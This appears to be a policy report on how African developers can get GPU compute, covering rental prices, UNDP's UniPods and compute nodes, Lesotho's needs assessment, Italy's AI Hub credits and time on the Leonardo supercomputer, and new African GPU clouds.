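The delay in reaching a GPU in London from Africa makes no practical difference to training, and little to a text service that takes several seconds to write an answer, though callers may notice it in a spoken conversation. Spheron gives round-trip times to London of 114 milliseconds from Lagos, 130 from Nairobi and 166 from Johannesburg. A GPU elsewhere in Africa would not always be quicker to reach. A round trip from Lagos to Nairobi takes 191 milliseconds, longer than Lagos to London, because much of the traffic between African countries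 travels through Europe.

### What teams can rent, and where

On 29 November 2026, Spheron, which rents out GPUs from several providers, charged $2.65 an hour for an H100, $4.87 for an H200 and $11.06 for a B200, a newer and faster chip. Customers who accepted that the provider could take the machine back at short notice paid $2.20, $3.32 and $5.22 respectively. Prices vary widely between companies. In December 2025, Manouan and colleagues found H100s for $1.61 to about $10 an hour and A100s for $0.67 to $4.

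A team in any African country can use these chips if it can pay, but most of the chips are on other continents. In July 2026 Spheron found no H100, H200 or B200 in South Africa, Nigeria or Kenya that a customer could rent online. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have data centres in South Africa but did not offer those GPUs there, and Cassava had committed its 3,000 GPUs to large customers. In Nigeria, the mobile operator MTN planned to add GPUs to its Lagos data centre in the second half of the year, while its rival Airtel had not announced rental terms for its site. The main commercial projects in Kenya, Egypt and Morocco had no GPUs running yet.

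Spheron sells access to GPUs elsewhere, so it has a reason to stress how little Africa offers. Its survey focuses on large providers and recent chips, and a smaller local company might well rent out an older GPU that is good enough for a pilot. Some of the projects may also have opened since July.

### Whether compute is the main obstacle

A team that can fine-tune a model for about $100 probably has bigger problems than GPU time, and data is often one of them. A team working in a language such as Kikuyu will run out of text long before it runs out of GPU-hours. The Government of Lesotho's *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho* (2026), delivered at a UN meeting on AI in July, says that many African countries have plenty of data in public records, but not in a form that AI systems can use. Staff would have to collect a ministry's paper files before more chips could help with scanning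 and transcribing them.

Skills are also scarce. According to Manouan and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of African students in higher education take scientific or technical subjects, and many of the most skilled people emigrate. They argue that buying large machines is hard to justify until a country has enough people to run and use them.

According to *Africa Data Centre Market 2026*, which summarises the association's report, data-centre operators wait a long time for new buildings to fill, and African companies are moving to cloud services only gradually. At the webinar Okonji covered, Zibi said that the big cloud companies follow demand, and that governments can create it by running their own systems locally. The slow take-up might suggest that African developers do not urgently need more compute, but this evidence covers data centres of every kind, and high prices can also leave space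 empty.

Poor connectivity limits how many people a finished tool can reach. Okonji reports that about 700 million Africans use 4G, 5G or fibre, which leaves roughly half the continent without a fast connection. In ITWeb Africa's *Lesotho pushes for equitable AI future*, Kanono Ramashamole, a senior official in Lesotho's technology ministry, listed affordable connectivity and reliable energy among the main needs of developing countries. The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* adds the concern that governments have to weigh data centres against immediate public needs.

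Others think compute has become the tighter limit. Obinna Isiadinso, who leads the IFC's data centre investments, said at an Africa Hyperscalers event that Africa had moved from a "connectivity gap" to a "compute gap", according to The Guardian Nigeria. Those investments give the IFC a stake in that view.

The Institute for Security Studies, which has no such stake, argued in 2026 that Africa's ambitions for governing AI will remain "aspirational" without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing.

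A speech contest in Rwanda is better evidence for this side. In 2025 the company Digital Umuganda held a month-long competition to build speech recognisers for Kinyarwanda. One track supplied 1,180 hours of transcribed speech and allowed up to 300 GPU-hours. That much time on an H100 costs about $800 at Spheron's price. Manouan and colleagues describe free Colab as a couple of hours a week, and at that rate it would take almost three years to use 300 hours. Even when the data has already been collected, a lack of compute can keep people from working on it.

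Compute also affects how fast people learn, because a beginner who sees one result a week will improve more slowly than one who sees ten a day. In their post for UNDP, Tsado and Lee estimate that a developer in a G7 country can revise a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer may wait up to six days. They do not say which training job they compared, and the gap would be much smaller for a light one.

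Their remarks on cloud credits offer evidence both for and against compute being the main obstacle. They complain that earlier US programmes failed to direct credits to people who would use them, but they also report that leading researchers use up their credits within a few months. They give no numbers. If the pattern is general, a shortage of compute is holding back a minority who already have data and skills, and giving more compute to everyone else would achieve little.

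No one seems to have tested which obstacle matters most, for example by giving some teams GPU time and others money for data. The available evidence suggests that compute is probably the main obstacle for students and unfunded teams, particularly those working on speech, and a serious one for any service that needs a GPU all day. A funded team adapting a text model is more likely to run short of good data or paying customers than of compute.

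### Lesotho's assessment

Lesotho, a country of about 2.3 million people, has chosen to study its needs before it builds a national data centre. The government published an AI policy on 17 August 2026 and opened a five-day workshop with the UN the same day, as CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* reports. Officials worked on a national AI strategy and a blueprint for the data centre. Nthomeng Majara, then acting prime minister, asked them to consider evidence, costs, water, energy and skills before making decisions, according to the Government of Lesotho's *DPM Commends Advancing Digital*.

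In September Prime Minister Samuel Matekane announced that Lesotho was the first country to use the UN's blueprint for national AI and data strategies. It had also begun the first phase of a national compute plan, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint*, whose full headline describes the country as starting with what it needs rather than what it builds. Lesotho is not waiting for the results to upgrade its existing high-performance computers. A minister said in May that this work was already under way, with money from a UN–India fund (TechAfrica News, 2026).

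The order matters because the assessment's findings affect whether a local facility is justified. If ten local teams would each use 500 GPU-hours a year, renting those 5,000 hours at $2.65 each would cost about $13,000. Owning the eight-GPU server described above would cost about $300,000 a year, or $60 for each hour used. A local facility would be easier to justify if the assessment found steady demand from hospitals, banks and ministries, or data that could not legally leave the country.

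The government has been less cautious about a much larger project. According to *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* (2026), it has signed a $6.2 billion agreement, worth nearly three times Lesotho's annual GDP, with the US company Convalt Energy for a hydropower plant and AI data centre at Kobong. The data centre would mainly serve regional and international customers, so a study of Lesotho's own needs could not show whether it is worth building. Convalt's largest completed project is an 8-megawatt plant in India. The partners still have to complete feasibility studies, environmental assessments and financing, and they do not expect to start construction before 2029.

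## UNDP's university workshops and compute nodes

While Lesotho studies how much compute it needs, UNDP has started to put GPUs in African universities. In August 2026, its Zambian office offered students at two universities free use of GPUs on campus if a panel chose their projects. This is the clearest public evidence that timbuktoo has compute to share, and the partnership with the GSMA may well supply compute to its "priority AI pilots" in a similar way. However, UNDP set up timbuktoo mainly to help young people start companies and added the GPUs recently.

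### Hubs, UniPods and policy labs

According to the University of Rwanda's *UNIPOD Background*, timbuktoo aims to create a $1 billion financing facility for young entrepreneurs. Over ten years, UNDP hopes to help 1,000 start-ups grow quickly, improve 50 million livelihoods and generate $10 billion in value.

The plan has eight hubs, each devoted to one theme. A group of incubators, venture capital firms and other investors manages each hub and oversees a venture builder, which helps set up companies, and a venture fund, which invests in them. UniPods, which are in public universities with strong technical departments, come earlier in the process. A student might make a prototype at a UniPod and then, if it looks like it could sell, take it to a hub for money and advice.

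UNDP originally planned to put the hubs in middle-income countries and the UniPods in low-income ones, but it has not kept to that division. South Africa and Nigeria, both middle-income countries, have UniPods. Zambia has two UniPods and a hub for mining technology, which UNDP describes in an undated vacancy notice for its Zambian office.

Africell also lists policy labs as part of timbuktoo, though the University of Rwanda's outline omits them. Their name suggests that they work with governments on rules that affect start-ups. They might help a team get permission to use public records, but they wouldn't help it get GPU time.

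### What a UniPod contains

A UniPod is mainly a place to make things. The one at the University of Rwanda is an open workshop for "digital fabrication", which means making objects from computer designs with machines such as 3D printers. It also has laboratories and helps people start businesses, according to the university's *About us*.

Togo's UniPod, at the University of Lomé, covers 1,200 square metres and has eight laboratories, an amphitheatre and an office that helps researchers license their inventions. UNDP spent about $1.6 million on it through timbuktoo, according to Togo First's *University of Lome inaugurates new innovation and technology department*. Builders had finished by July 2024, and the UniPod opened in February 2025, after the equipment was installed. Ecofin Agency's *Senegal Partners UNDP to Advance AI and Digital Governance* (2026) puts the cost of a UniPod in Senegal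 at $1 million.

Togo's whole UniPod cost as much as three to five servers with eight H100s each, at the prices that Manouan and colleagues give. An ordinary UniPod budget, which must also cover a building and laboratories, therefore leaves little money for GPUs. UNDP was still buying equipment for new UniPods in mid-2026. UNDP's *Procurement* (2026) invited bids to supply one in Eswatini with computer systems and other equipment for purposes that include advanced manufacturing.

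The best figures on how much people use a UniPod come from Rwanda. UNDP's *Made on Site at the UniPod* reports more than 60 final-year student projects, over 37 active programmes and more than 1,000 young visitors a year. It describes laboratories that were quiet in the morning, though students reportedly often worked there late into the evening and sometimes overnight. It also describes members of the national police using the design laboratory. The building is busy, but these figures don't measure how many of the projects became products.

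In July 2025 an adviser from the African Union's development agency visited the UniPod in Malawi to look for partnerships and judge whether it could contribute to the agency's plans for industry. The visit was probably too brief to count as an evaluation, although the headline of UNDP's *AUDA-NEPAD Assesses Malawi’s UniPod as a Continental Model for Innovation and Industrialisation* (2025) calls it an assessment.

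UNDP was setting up 13 UniPods when it opened the one in Malawi in March 2024, a week after Zambia's first (UNDP, 2024). When it opened one at the University of Johannesburg in November 2025, 14 other universities already belonged to the UniPod network (UNDP, 2025). Nigeria has since added several, so the total is now probably above 20.

### The AI UniPods in Addis Ababa and Lagos

Two UniPods that opened in 2026 specialise in AI. They have similar names but different owners and funders, which affects what UNDP can promise a pilot.

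The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a government body founded in 2020, opened the first on 16 February with UNDP and Addis Ababa University. UniPods are normally on a campus, but this one is in the institute's headquarters. The university's president said students and teaching staff would have access. According to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026), the building has laboratories, robotics equipment, design studios and "high-performance computing systems", which could mean one GPU server or many.

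UNDP paid for the computers, other equipment, software, furniture and training, but it does not say who owns the machines now. The institute controls the building, so its staff presumably decide who can use the machines, though UNDP may have attached conditions to its funding.

In TechAfrica News' *Ethiopia Launches AI UniPod to Drive Homegrown Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Temesgen Tiruneh presents the UniPod as a move away from dependence on imported technology, though Ethiopia will still have to import the chips. The more immediate benefit for a local team is avoiding Ethiopia's currency restrictions and import taxes, because UNDP has already bought the chips. UN agencies can usually import equipment for official use without paying duty.

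Ahunna Eziakonwa, who heads UNDP's Africa bureau, said at the opening that the UniPod could be useful to other countries too. *Ethiopia Hosts Pan-African AI Residency for 51 Innovators* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 51 AI innovators from 12 African countries came to Addis Ababa in November for a residency programme. Eziakonwa seems to have had this sort of event in mind, although the residency may have taken place elsewhere in the city.

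The Lagos UniPod took longer. The University of Lagos held a ground-breaking ceremony in July 2024, which the newspaper THISDAY reported as a launch in *UNDP’s Artificial Intelligence UNIPOD launched in UniLag* (2024). The government opened the finished UniPod 21 months later, on 7 April 2026, and officials called that a launch as well. A compute site that UNDP is said to have "launched" may therefore not have computers yet.

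Nigeria's government paid for most or all of the AI UniPod at the University of Lagos. UNDP's *Nigeria Flags Off AI UniPod at University of Lagos* (2026) reports more than 30 billion naira of public investment in a first group of seven UniPods, including the one in Lagos. At 2026 exchange rates, that is about $20–22 million, or an average of roughly $3 million each, nearly twice what UNDP spent in Togo. The release doesn't break down the investment by site or describe the computers in Lagos, so the AI UniPod's share could differ considerably from the average.

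The other six specialise in subjects such as farming, mining and manufacturing. In *Transforming Tertiary Education for Economic Growth*, published on UNDP's website in May, Chanda-Ginsberg and Oresanya (2026) wrote that Nigeria had established all seven in the previous 18 months. In its April release, UNDP had described the one in Kaduna as "ongoing" and said that more would open over the coming weeks and months. Chanda-Ginsberg and Oresanya also say that teams in Lagos are already working on healthcare, finance and energy, but not how many teams there are or what they have built.

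The release calls Nigeria's network "nationally owned" and limits UNDP's role to technical support, expertise and helping the parts work together. If one of the partnership's pilots needed GPU time in Lagos, UNDP would probably have to ask the university or the government. It would have a stronger claim in Addis Ababa because it bought the machines there.

### The compute nodes

UNDP has a separate plan for small GPU installations called timbuktoo AI Compute Nodes. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (December 2025) contains the main description and says that UNDP is "setting up" the nodes. They are intended for local start-ups, universities and "creators", who will be able to train and test models without paying for expensive cloud services abroad. The article does not mention using the nodes to run finished tools for the public, which would occupy a GPU all day.

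UNDP gives three main reasons for putting the nodes in Africa: they should save users money, help protect privacy and national control of data, and give local people a place to learn. It planned to start training IT staff and UniPod teams in 2026 and later add vocational courses at the UniPods, because most of the workers who install data centres in Africa come from abroad.

The article does not give the number or type of GPUs, the institutions that host them, the price (if any) or how to request time, which is most of what a team would need to know before applying. The hardware matters a great deal because a single 24 GB card would limit a team to LoRA on fairly small models, while four H200s would be enough to repeat the full fine-tuning of the smaller Sunflower model.

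#### Power supply

UNDP designed the nodes to run on renewable energy "when available", so they presumably use the grid or a generator at other times. Between 2020 and 2024, UNDP invested $4.5 million in clean-energy systems it describes as solar-hybrid (solar panels combined with another power source). It says the systems now support computing and digital services in Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia.

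Solar power suits a small node better than a large one. A server with eight H100s and its cooling draws about 14 kilowatts, or 336 kilowatt-hours a day. With the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, it would need about 70 kilowatts of panels, plus enough batteries to last the night. A machine with two gaming cards would need about a tenth as much solar and battery capacity. Training jobs can be delayed, so a host could also save on batteries by running them only in the daytime.

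#### The claimed saving

UNDP says the nodes "will reduce operational costs by up to $600,000 a year". It does not say whose costs these are, what it is comparing them with, or whether the figure covers one node or all of them.

If UNDP means the cost of electricity, the $600,000 figure looks too high. An eight-GPU server uses about $18,000 of electricity a year, so even with free solar power, the nodes would need about 33 such servers (264 GPUs) to save that much, which is a lot for a network of small installations.

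The $600,000 is more plausible as an estimate of the cloud bills that users would avoid. At Spheron's price of $2.65 an hour, it would pay for about 226,000 GPU-hours, or 26 H100s running constantly for a year. At the $6.98 that Microsoft charged, it would pay for only about ten. Six nodes could have 10 to 26 GPUs between them. But the $600,000 saving doesn't account for the cost of the nodes. On the estimate used for Lesotho, owning and staffing eight GPUs costs about $300,000 a year. At that rate, 26 would cost almost $1 million, which is more than renting them from Spheron, while ten would cost about $375,000, which is less than renting them from Microsoft. Lower salaries, or staff who look after several machines, would reduce the cost of the nodes in both cases.

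The figure could also refer to the solar systems. A saving of $600,000 a year would repay the $4.5 million in seven and a half years, which is reasonable for solar power. But this is only a guess, because UNDP makes the claim straight after describing the nodes. Whatever the figure refers to, it is a forecast of the most UNDP expects to save, and it is too vague to use in a budget.

#### Planned and working sites

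UNDP's Zambian vacancy notice describes a programme of "decentralized" AI compute called Timbuktoo EDGE. It has much the same aims as the Compute Nodes and is probably the same programme or its successor. The notice calls Zambia "one of the identified countries" for EDGE, which suggests that the programme is still only planned there. The new employee would help document what equipment the programme requires, what users need, how they get access to the machines and how much they use the GPUs.

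By August 2026 the Zambian office was telling students that both of the country's UniPods already had GPUs on campus. The notice may date from before the machines arrived, or UNDP may have installed them before setting the rules. One of the two sites may also have had private support. Open Zambia's *Stanbic Bank and UNDP Launch Two-Year Partnership to Drive Youth Employment* reports that the bank and UNDP agreed to set up an AI hub at the University of Zambia, which could be the AI UniPod there.

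The table separates the sites by how much UNDP has said about their computers.

| Country | Site | Evidence of working compute |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | UniPods at Copperbelt University and the University of Zambia | UNDP offered students GPUs on both campuses in August 2026 |
| Ethiopia | AI UniPod in Addis Ababa | It opened with "high-performance computing systems", but UNDP does not call it a compute node |
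| Nigeria | AI UniPod in Lagos | It has opened, but UNDP has not described its computers |
| Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo | Each has a UniPod, but UNDP's 2025 article does not place a node there | UNDP says solar-hybrid systems support computing in these countries |
| Kenya | UNDP's 2025 article names no site | Same as for the four countries above |

Only Zambia's entry explains both where and how a user can get GPU time. UNDP has since published a study of six deployments, so the last five countries probably have working machines too.

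### UNDP's study of six deployments

The 2026 study *Local AI compute infrastructure in Africa* draws lessons on governance and effective use from six "country-hosted" deployments, according to its subtitle. UNDP says it examines how to get from "investment in advanced computing infrastructure to sustained national capability and public value".

"Country-hosted" suggests that national institutions such as universities house the equipment. Governance would cover who can use it, who decides when two users want the same hours, and what data users can put on it. Effective use presumably means enough people use the machines for work that justifies the cost.

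In its short description, UNDP doesn't name the six countries, explain how it studied them or say how many GPU-hours people used. The countries are probably Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia, because UNDP connected those six with solar-powered computing in December 2025. Five of them also sent young innovators to a UNDP workshop on AI in December 2026, though neither fact proves that these are the countries UNDP studied.

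The description does not list any failures or recommendations either. The Zambian vacancy notice gives some idea of what can go wrong, warning that without technical staff, AI projects "risk remaining at the level of strategy, dialogue, or infrastructure procurement". The office was hiring, so it had a reason to stress the need, but the statement is still franker than UNDP's press releases usually are. The notice proposes a modest solution. One assistant would support two UniPods, the mining hub and the EDGE programme, while Manouan and colleagues budget for specialists to look after a single server.

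Low use is a serious risk even for a programme with many users. A server with eight GPUs provides about 70,000 GPU-hours a year. If twenty student teams each used 500 hours, which is generous for fine-tuning, they would use only 14% of that. At $300,000 a year, each hour used would cost $30, more than ten times Spheron's price for an H100. To lower that cost, a host would have to buy a smaller machine or open it to start-ups, researchers and perhaps users in neighbouring countries. Opening it to these groups would require the sort of rules that the study's title calls governance.

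UNDP is assessing its own programme. It has records and contacts that an outside evaluator would struggle to get, and a study of "lessons" leaves room to report what went badly. But UNDP is also raising money for timbuktoo and would find it awkward to conclude that renting GPUs abroad would have been cheaper. The most useful check would be for UNDP to publish the hours available and used at each site, along with the full cost, so that others could make the comparison.

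### From a ministry's problem to GPU time

In Zambia, a project can get access to one of these machines through timbuktoo's AI for Public Good Challenge, which covers five African countries. UNDP's *Call for Applications* (2026), which the Zambian office published on 18 August, sets out the steps.

Government institutions began by submitting problems from their own work. The road safety agency wants to identify what makes accidents more likely, and the revenue authority wants help checking documents. The home affairs department offered a choice between guidance for passport applicants and a way to search old national registration cards. The meteorological department wants to make climate information easier to understand, and Lusaka's city council wants an assistant to answer residents' questions.

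Students then formed teams of three to five and applied to work on one of these problems by 11 September. Members had to be at the same university and come from at least two disciplines, and at least one needed technical skills. A panel judged the applications on the mix of disciplines, the proposed approach, the team's experience and how clearly it had divided the work. The published criteria do not include an estimate of GPU-hours or evidence that the government institution has usable data, although computing needs and data availability could each determine whether a project is possible in three months.

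Teams selected by the panel get free GPU time, mentors and stipends. UNDP pays the stipends when teams reach milestones of sufficient quality. Teams have three months to design, build and test a tool. The call promises "no cloud costs, no access barriers", but only current students at the two universities can apply. The call does not specify how teams will share the GPUs, for example whether each gets a fixed allowance or waits in a queue.

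The five problems would use the machines very differently. For the old registration cards, a team could correct the transcripts of a few thousand scanned cards, fine-tune a model to read the rest, and process the whole archive. This needs a GPU only for a limited time, so a shared node suits it well. The road safety problem might need no GPU at all if the agency has good accident records, because ordinary statistical methods could handle much of the analysis. The city council's assistant could use an existing model that looks up answers in council documents, with little or no training. But if residents were to rely on it after the Challenge, the council would need a GPU that is always on or a commercial provider to run the model.

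Even a very small node could handle the building stage. One GPU provides about 2,200 hours in three months, so five teams sharing it would have about 440 hours each, close to the 500 hours that a modest pilot might need for training. The teams would have to use it on nights and weekends too, and a team that left its model running for test users would quickly use up the others' hours.

UNDP calls the campus machines "sovereign" computing infrastructure, a term for computing capacity located in a country and under its legal or operational control. In the Challenge, a tax authority or passport office may refuse to send people's records to a company abroad. Keeping the computer in Zambia removes that objection, but it does not make the data safe. Students sharing a university machine still need permission to see the records, and the host has to stop one team from reading another's files. The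 vacancy notice lists data management and safeguards among the subjects that UNDP's new assistant would help document.

At the end, the teams present their tools at a national showcase. One team from each UniPod then goes to a Pan-African final attended by officials, companies and development finance institutions. This gives two Zambian teams a chance to meet people who might pay for their work.

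In the first week of December, young innovators from South Africa, Rwanda, Malawi, Zambia and Togo met in Johannesburg for five days to work on AI tools. *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg* (Whitehead, 2026) calls it an "AI sovereignty" workshop in its headline. The Challenge also covers five countries, probably the same ones, so some of the participants may have come from its teams. But the workshop is unlikely to have been the final, because Zambian applications closed on 11 September and a team that started the next day would not have finished its three months until 12 December.

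None of these accounts links the Challenge to the GSMA agreement. The Zambian call, which UNDP published six weeks before the signing, does not mention the GSMA. Tanner's summary of the agreement mentions UniPods but not the Challenge, and Whitehead's summary of the Johannesburg workshop does not mention the GSMA.

A connection would still make sense, because the Challenge produces tools that a public institution has already said it needs, and some of them, such as the climate information service, would reach more people through a mobile operator. UNDP also argued in its December 2025 article that telecom firms should "localize hardware, skills, and services", so it was looking to the industry for help with infrastructure well before it signed with the GSMA. However, to use the same GPUs for the partnership's pilots, UNDP would have to open them to people other than students. UNDP listed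 start-ups among the nodes' intended users in its article, but they cannot apply through the Zambian call.

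## Renting or borrowing compute elsewhere

A start-up that cannot use a UniPod's GPUs can look for donated cloud credits, apply for time on a foreign supercomputer, or rent chips abroad or from one of the GPU clouds now opening in Africa. UNDP already arranges credits and supercomputer time through a separate programme with Italy. UNDP could use the same approach to "improve access to compute" for the partnership's pilots without installing more chips, though neither UNDP nor the GSMA has said it will.

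### Cloud credits from the AI Hub

UNDP and Italy's industry ministry run the AI Hub for Sustainable Development from Rome. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025) reports that it opened in June 2025 with the G7's endorsement. The Hub is part of the Mattei Plan, Italy's framework for cooperation with Africa. Its main offer to start-ups is the Compute Accelerator Programme. UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) scheduled the first round for October 2025 to March 2026, with 20 places for ventures that already had a market and an immediate need for compute, and 100 for early-stage ventures with "limited readiness". Both groups were to get credits, technical mentoring, help with recruitment and introductions to foreign partners.

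Companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft deduct their list price from a team's credits for every hour of use, until the balance runs out or expires. A dollar of credit can buy less than a dollar of cash because the team can't spend it at a cheaper provider. At Microsoft's December 2025 price of $6.98 an hour for an H100, $10,000 in credits buys about 1,400 GPU-hours. The same sum in cash buys nearly 3,800 at Spheron's price.

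Only teams from 14 countries could apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*. These included Kenya, Egypt, Ghana and Ethiopia, but not Nigeria, South Africa or Uganda. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*, reports that the Hub chose 120 ventures from more than 300 applications and supported them from November to April, a month later than planned. That would be an acceptance rate of up to 40%. However, UNA Boulder's *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder* attributes "over 300 applications" to an earlier pilot in 2024, so one account may link the figure to the wrong programme.

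In February 2026 the Hub and Cineca, which runs Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that, according to the Italian ambassador to Kenya, this included credits from AWS and Microsoft. The 130 are probably the 120 ventures plus ten companies that build data centres and other infrastructure, since those are Africa Solutions Media Hub's figures for the Hub's first cohorts.

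An equal share would be about 11,500 GPU-hours each, or 23 times the 500 hours that a modest pilot might need for training. That is a lot of compute for a start-up, even though Leonardo's older chips do perhaps a third to a half of an H100's work in an hour. It is small by the standards of national research programmes. In 2026, UKRI, Britain's public research funder, let a single project apply for up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

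Nobody has published how many of the hours the ventures used. UNDP announced the hours in a February headline, the ambassador called them "distributed", and the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi lists them as "deployed". UNA Boulder uses the more cautious "made available" and also reports more than $3 million in compute credits. At Microsoft's H100 price, $3 million would buy only about 430,000 hours, so most of the 1.5 million hours probably came from Leonardo, unless the credits were spent on much cheaper chips. The source matters to anyone running a service, because a team can serve users from a cloud account but not, in practice, from Leonardo.

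The published results are mostly descriptions of companies. UNDP's brief *Compute Unlocked*, released in June, profiles what the ventures had built. UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) mentions Chestify AI Labs, whose software has helped screen nearly 50,000 patients' chest X-rays, and DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company that identifies crop diseases from photographs. Chestify may have screened many of those patients before it received any help. DeepLeaf reports accuracy of around 96%, but it did not sign an agreement with an Italian agricultural institute to validate its models scientifically until June. Neither example shows what a venture did with its GPU-hours that it could not have done without them.

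The first round is over, so a pilot that the GSMA partnership chooses now would have to wait for another round or persuade UNDP to make an exception. The Hub expects "future cohorts" and is preparing training guides for them.

### Time on Leonardo

Leonardo is in Bologna. Its GPU section has 3,456 servers with four Nvidia chips each, according to EXCELLERAT, a European centre that supports engineering software. That makes 13,824 GPUs, more than four times as many as Cassava has in South Africa. Together they could deliver the Hub's 1.5 million hours in about four and a half days. Each chip is a version of the A100 with 64 GB of memory, so one server has 256 GB of GPU memory, enough to fully fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model.

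Researchers normally get computing time by answering a call for proposals. Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* lists European calls through EuroHPC and Italian calls through ISCRA and ICSC. Experts review each proposal, and successful applicants use the machine free. Cineca makes ISCRA awards twice a year, according to its *ISCRA Projects*, so a team that just misses a deadline could wait months.

Companies have a faster route through the "AI Factories", supercomputing centres that the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, has opened to industry. Time is free for small AI companies that use it for innovation, according to Adra (2025), a European AI industry association. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a Playground mode that gives beginners access within two working days. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, teams experienced with supercomputers can request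 up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months and get approval within four working days. That is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for the full three months. Larger projects can last up to a year, and EuroHPC JU evaluates those applications twice a month.

These terms would suit most pilots well, but few African companies qualify. Applicants must be in an EU country, a state that takes part in EuroHPC, or a country associated with certain EU programmes. Tunisia is associated with the EU's research programmes, so a Tunisian start-up might be eligible, but a Ugandan or Nigerian one would not.

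Cineca also allocates time by separate agreement, outside the calls, and the AI Hub's ventures presumably got theirs this way. If so, their access depends on UNDP and the Italian government continuing the arrangement. They can't reapply to EuroHPC when the arrangement ends, as a European company can. Uhura Solutions, which makes AI software for the financial sector, won an extension of 4,500 node-hours (18,000 GPU-hours, at four GPUs per node) over 12 months after a positive evaluation, according to EuroCC Montenegro's *Uhura Solutions Awarded Extension and Additional HPC Resources on Leonardo Supercomputer* (2026).

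Using Leonardo takes more preparation than renting a cloud machine. A new user registers, joins an approved project, copies the data and the starting model to Cineca's storage, and submits a job to scheduling software called Slurm, which holds it in a queue until enough nodes are free. The nodes that do the calculations have no internet connection, according to the course notes in ENCCS's *1M*, so everything the job needs must be in place before it starts. This also means that a farmer's phone could not send a question to a model running on one of these nodes. Leonardo is for training and for processing large batches of data, and a team that has finished training must take its model elsewhere.

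### What Crane AI Labs did with Luganda

The best-documented African user of Leonardo is Crane AI Labs, a small company from Kampala. Kato Steven Mubiru, one of its founders, recounts in *From Reviewing Words to Building Africa's AI* that he started by checking a spreadsheet of Luganda words for a research group. He and his co-founder, Bakunga Bronson, later built models small enough to run offline on a phone.

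Crane trained a speech recogniser and a text-to-speech model for Luganda on Leonardo. The text-to-speech model can imitate a voice from a short sample without further training on that speaker. Crane trained it entirely on Cineca's A100s, according to AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (2026). UNDP calls Crane the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer. Uganda was not among the accelerator's 14 countries and is not among the Hub's 18 partner countries, so Crane must have gained access by another route or as an exception. Other pilots from unlisted countries may be able to do the same.

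Crane's team compared the two kinds of help: "Cloud credits let you experiment. CINECA lets you build." This is plausible for speech, where one run can occupy eight GPUs for a day and quickly use up a small balance of credits. But the Hub published the remark in a release celebrating its partnership with Italy, and did not report how many GPU-hours Crane used or the models' error rates. It is therefore unclear from the release whether Crane needed a supercomputer or could have done as well by renting GPUs for a few thousand dollars.

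In May 2026 the Hub showed offline voice tools in Swahili and Luganda at GITEX Kenya, a technology fair in Nairobi. The live Swahili demonstration used speech models from MsingiAI, a Kenyan company, and a language model from Crane that generated the answers. Crane based its model on Google's Gemma 3 1B, which it found gave the best Swahili translation for its size, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Because the tools run on the phone, they avoid the cost of keeping a GPU running, which was the largest cost in the earlier estimates for a pilot. This saving applies only to tasks that a very small model can do.

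### The Bologna agreements

A month later, African start-ups and European companies signed seven agreements in Bologna, again under the AI Hub. Only some of them concern compute. IRIS Africa and the Africa Compute Fund, a Kenyan company building a platform to host African models, agreed to widen access to AI infrastructure. IRIS Africa also signed with Crane, to work on local languages and voice tools, and with Chestify. Twist, a company backed by an Italian investment fund, made parallel agreements with Crane and the Africa Compute Fund and "expressed interest" in providing refurbished phones and laptops for offline voice tools. Enough of these devices could help Crane's users more than extra GPU time would.

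The Africa Compute Fund's platform, Monarch, is meant to solve the problem that Leonardo leaves. A developer would put a finished model on it, customers would pay in advance for each request, and the developer would get part of the money. In May the AI Hub said the fund was still building the platform and was talking to Crane, MsingiAI and others about using it.

Several Italian and African institutions also signed a statement of intent in Bologna to work together on energy-efficient computing, cooling, data rules, and small data centres that can cope with an unsteady power supply. UNDP's announcement includes no compute or funding amounts and no deadlines for any of these agreements, so a pilot cannot yet count on them for GPU-hours.

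### GPU clouds in Africa

The commercial supply in Africa is growing, but companies often announce a site long before a small team can rent anything there.

Cassava has the most GPUs running. Abudu and Awino, who work for its AI business, say its rental service is open to developers and researchers as well as large companies, but by July 2026 Cassava had committed its South African GPUs to large customers. TeckNexus' *African AI Data Centres*, an undated article apparently from 2025, reports that Cassava planned five AI sites within 12 months, in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. Spheron's survey found nothing that customers could rent online outside South Africa yet.

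MTN had less to offer in July. TeckNexus reports that MTN's first AI-ready data centre, in Nigeria, costs about $240 million, and that the company is in talks with American and European partners about funding more. MTN intends to lease out the capacity. Its GPUs were due in Lagos in the second half of 2026, and anyone planning a pilot around them would first need a price and an opening date.

Stratos Lab, a Johannesburg cloud company, is further along. On 26 August it and three partners said they had begun installing more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 chips in South Africa. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026) notes that the companies gave no opening date or investment figure. Three weeks later, Goldstuck's *SA gets a 400-GPU AI cloud* (2026) reported that companies could now rent the chips, but also that Stratos Lab "will sell" access, so the service has probably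 opened or is about to. Customers will be able to rent a whole physical server, GPU time, or a managed system with the software already set up.

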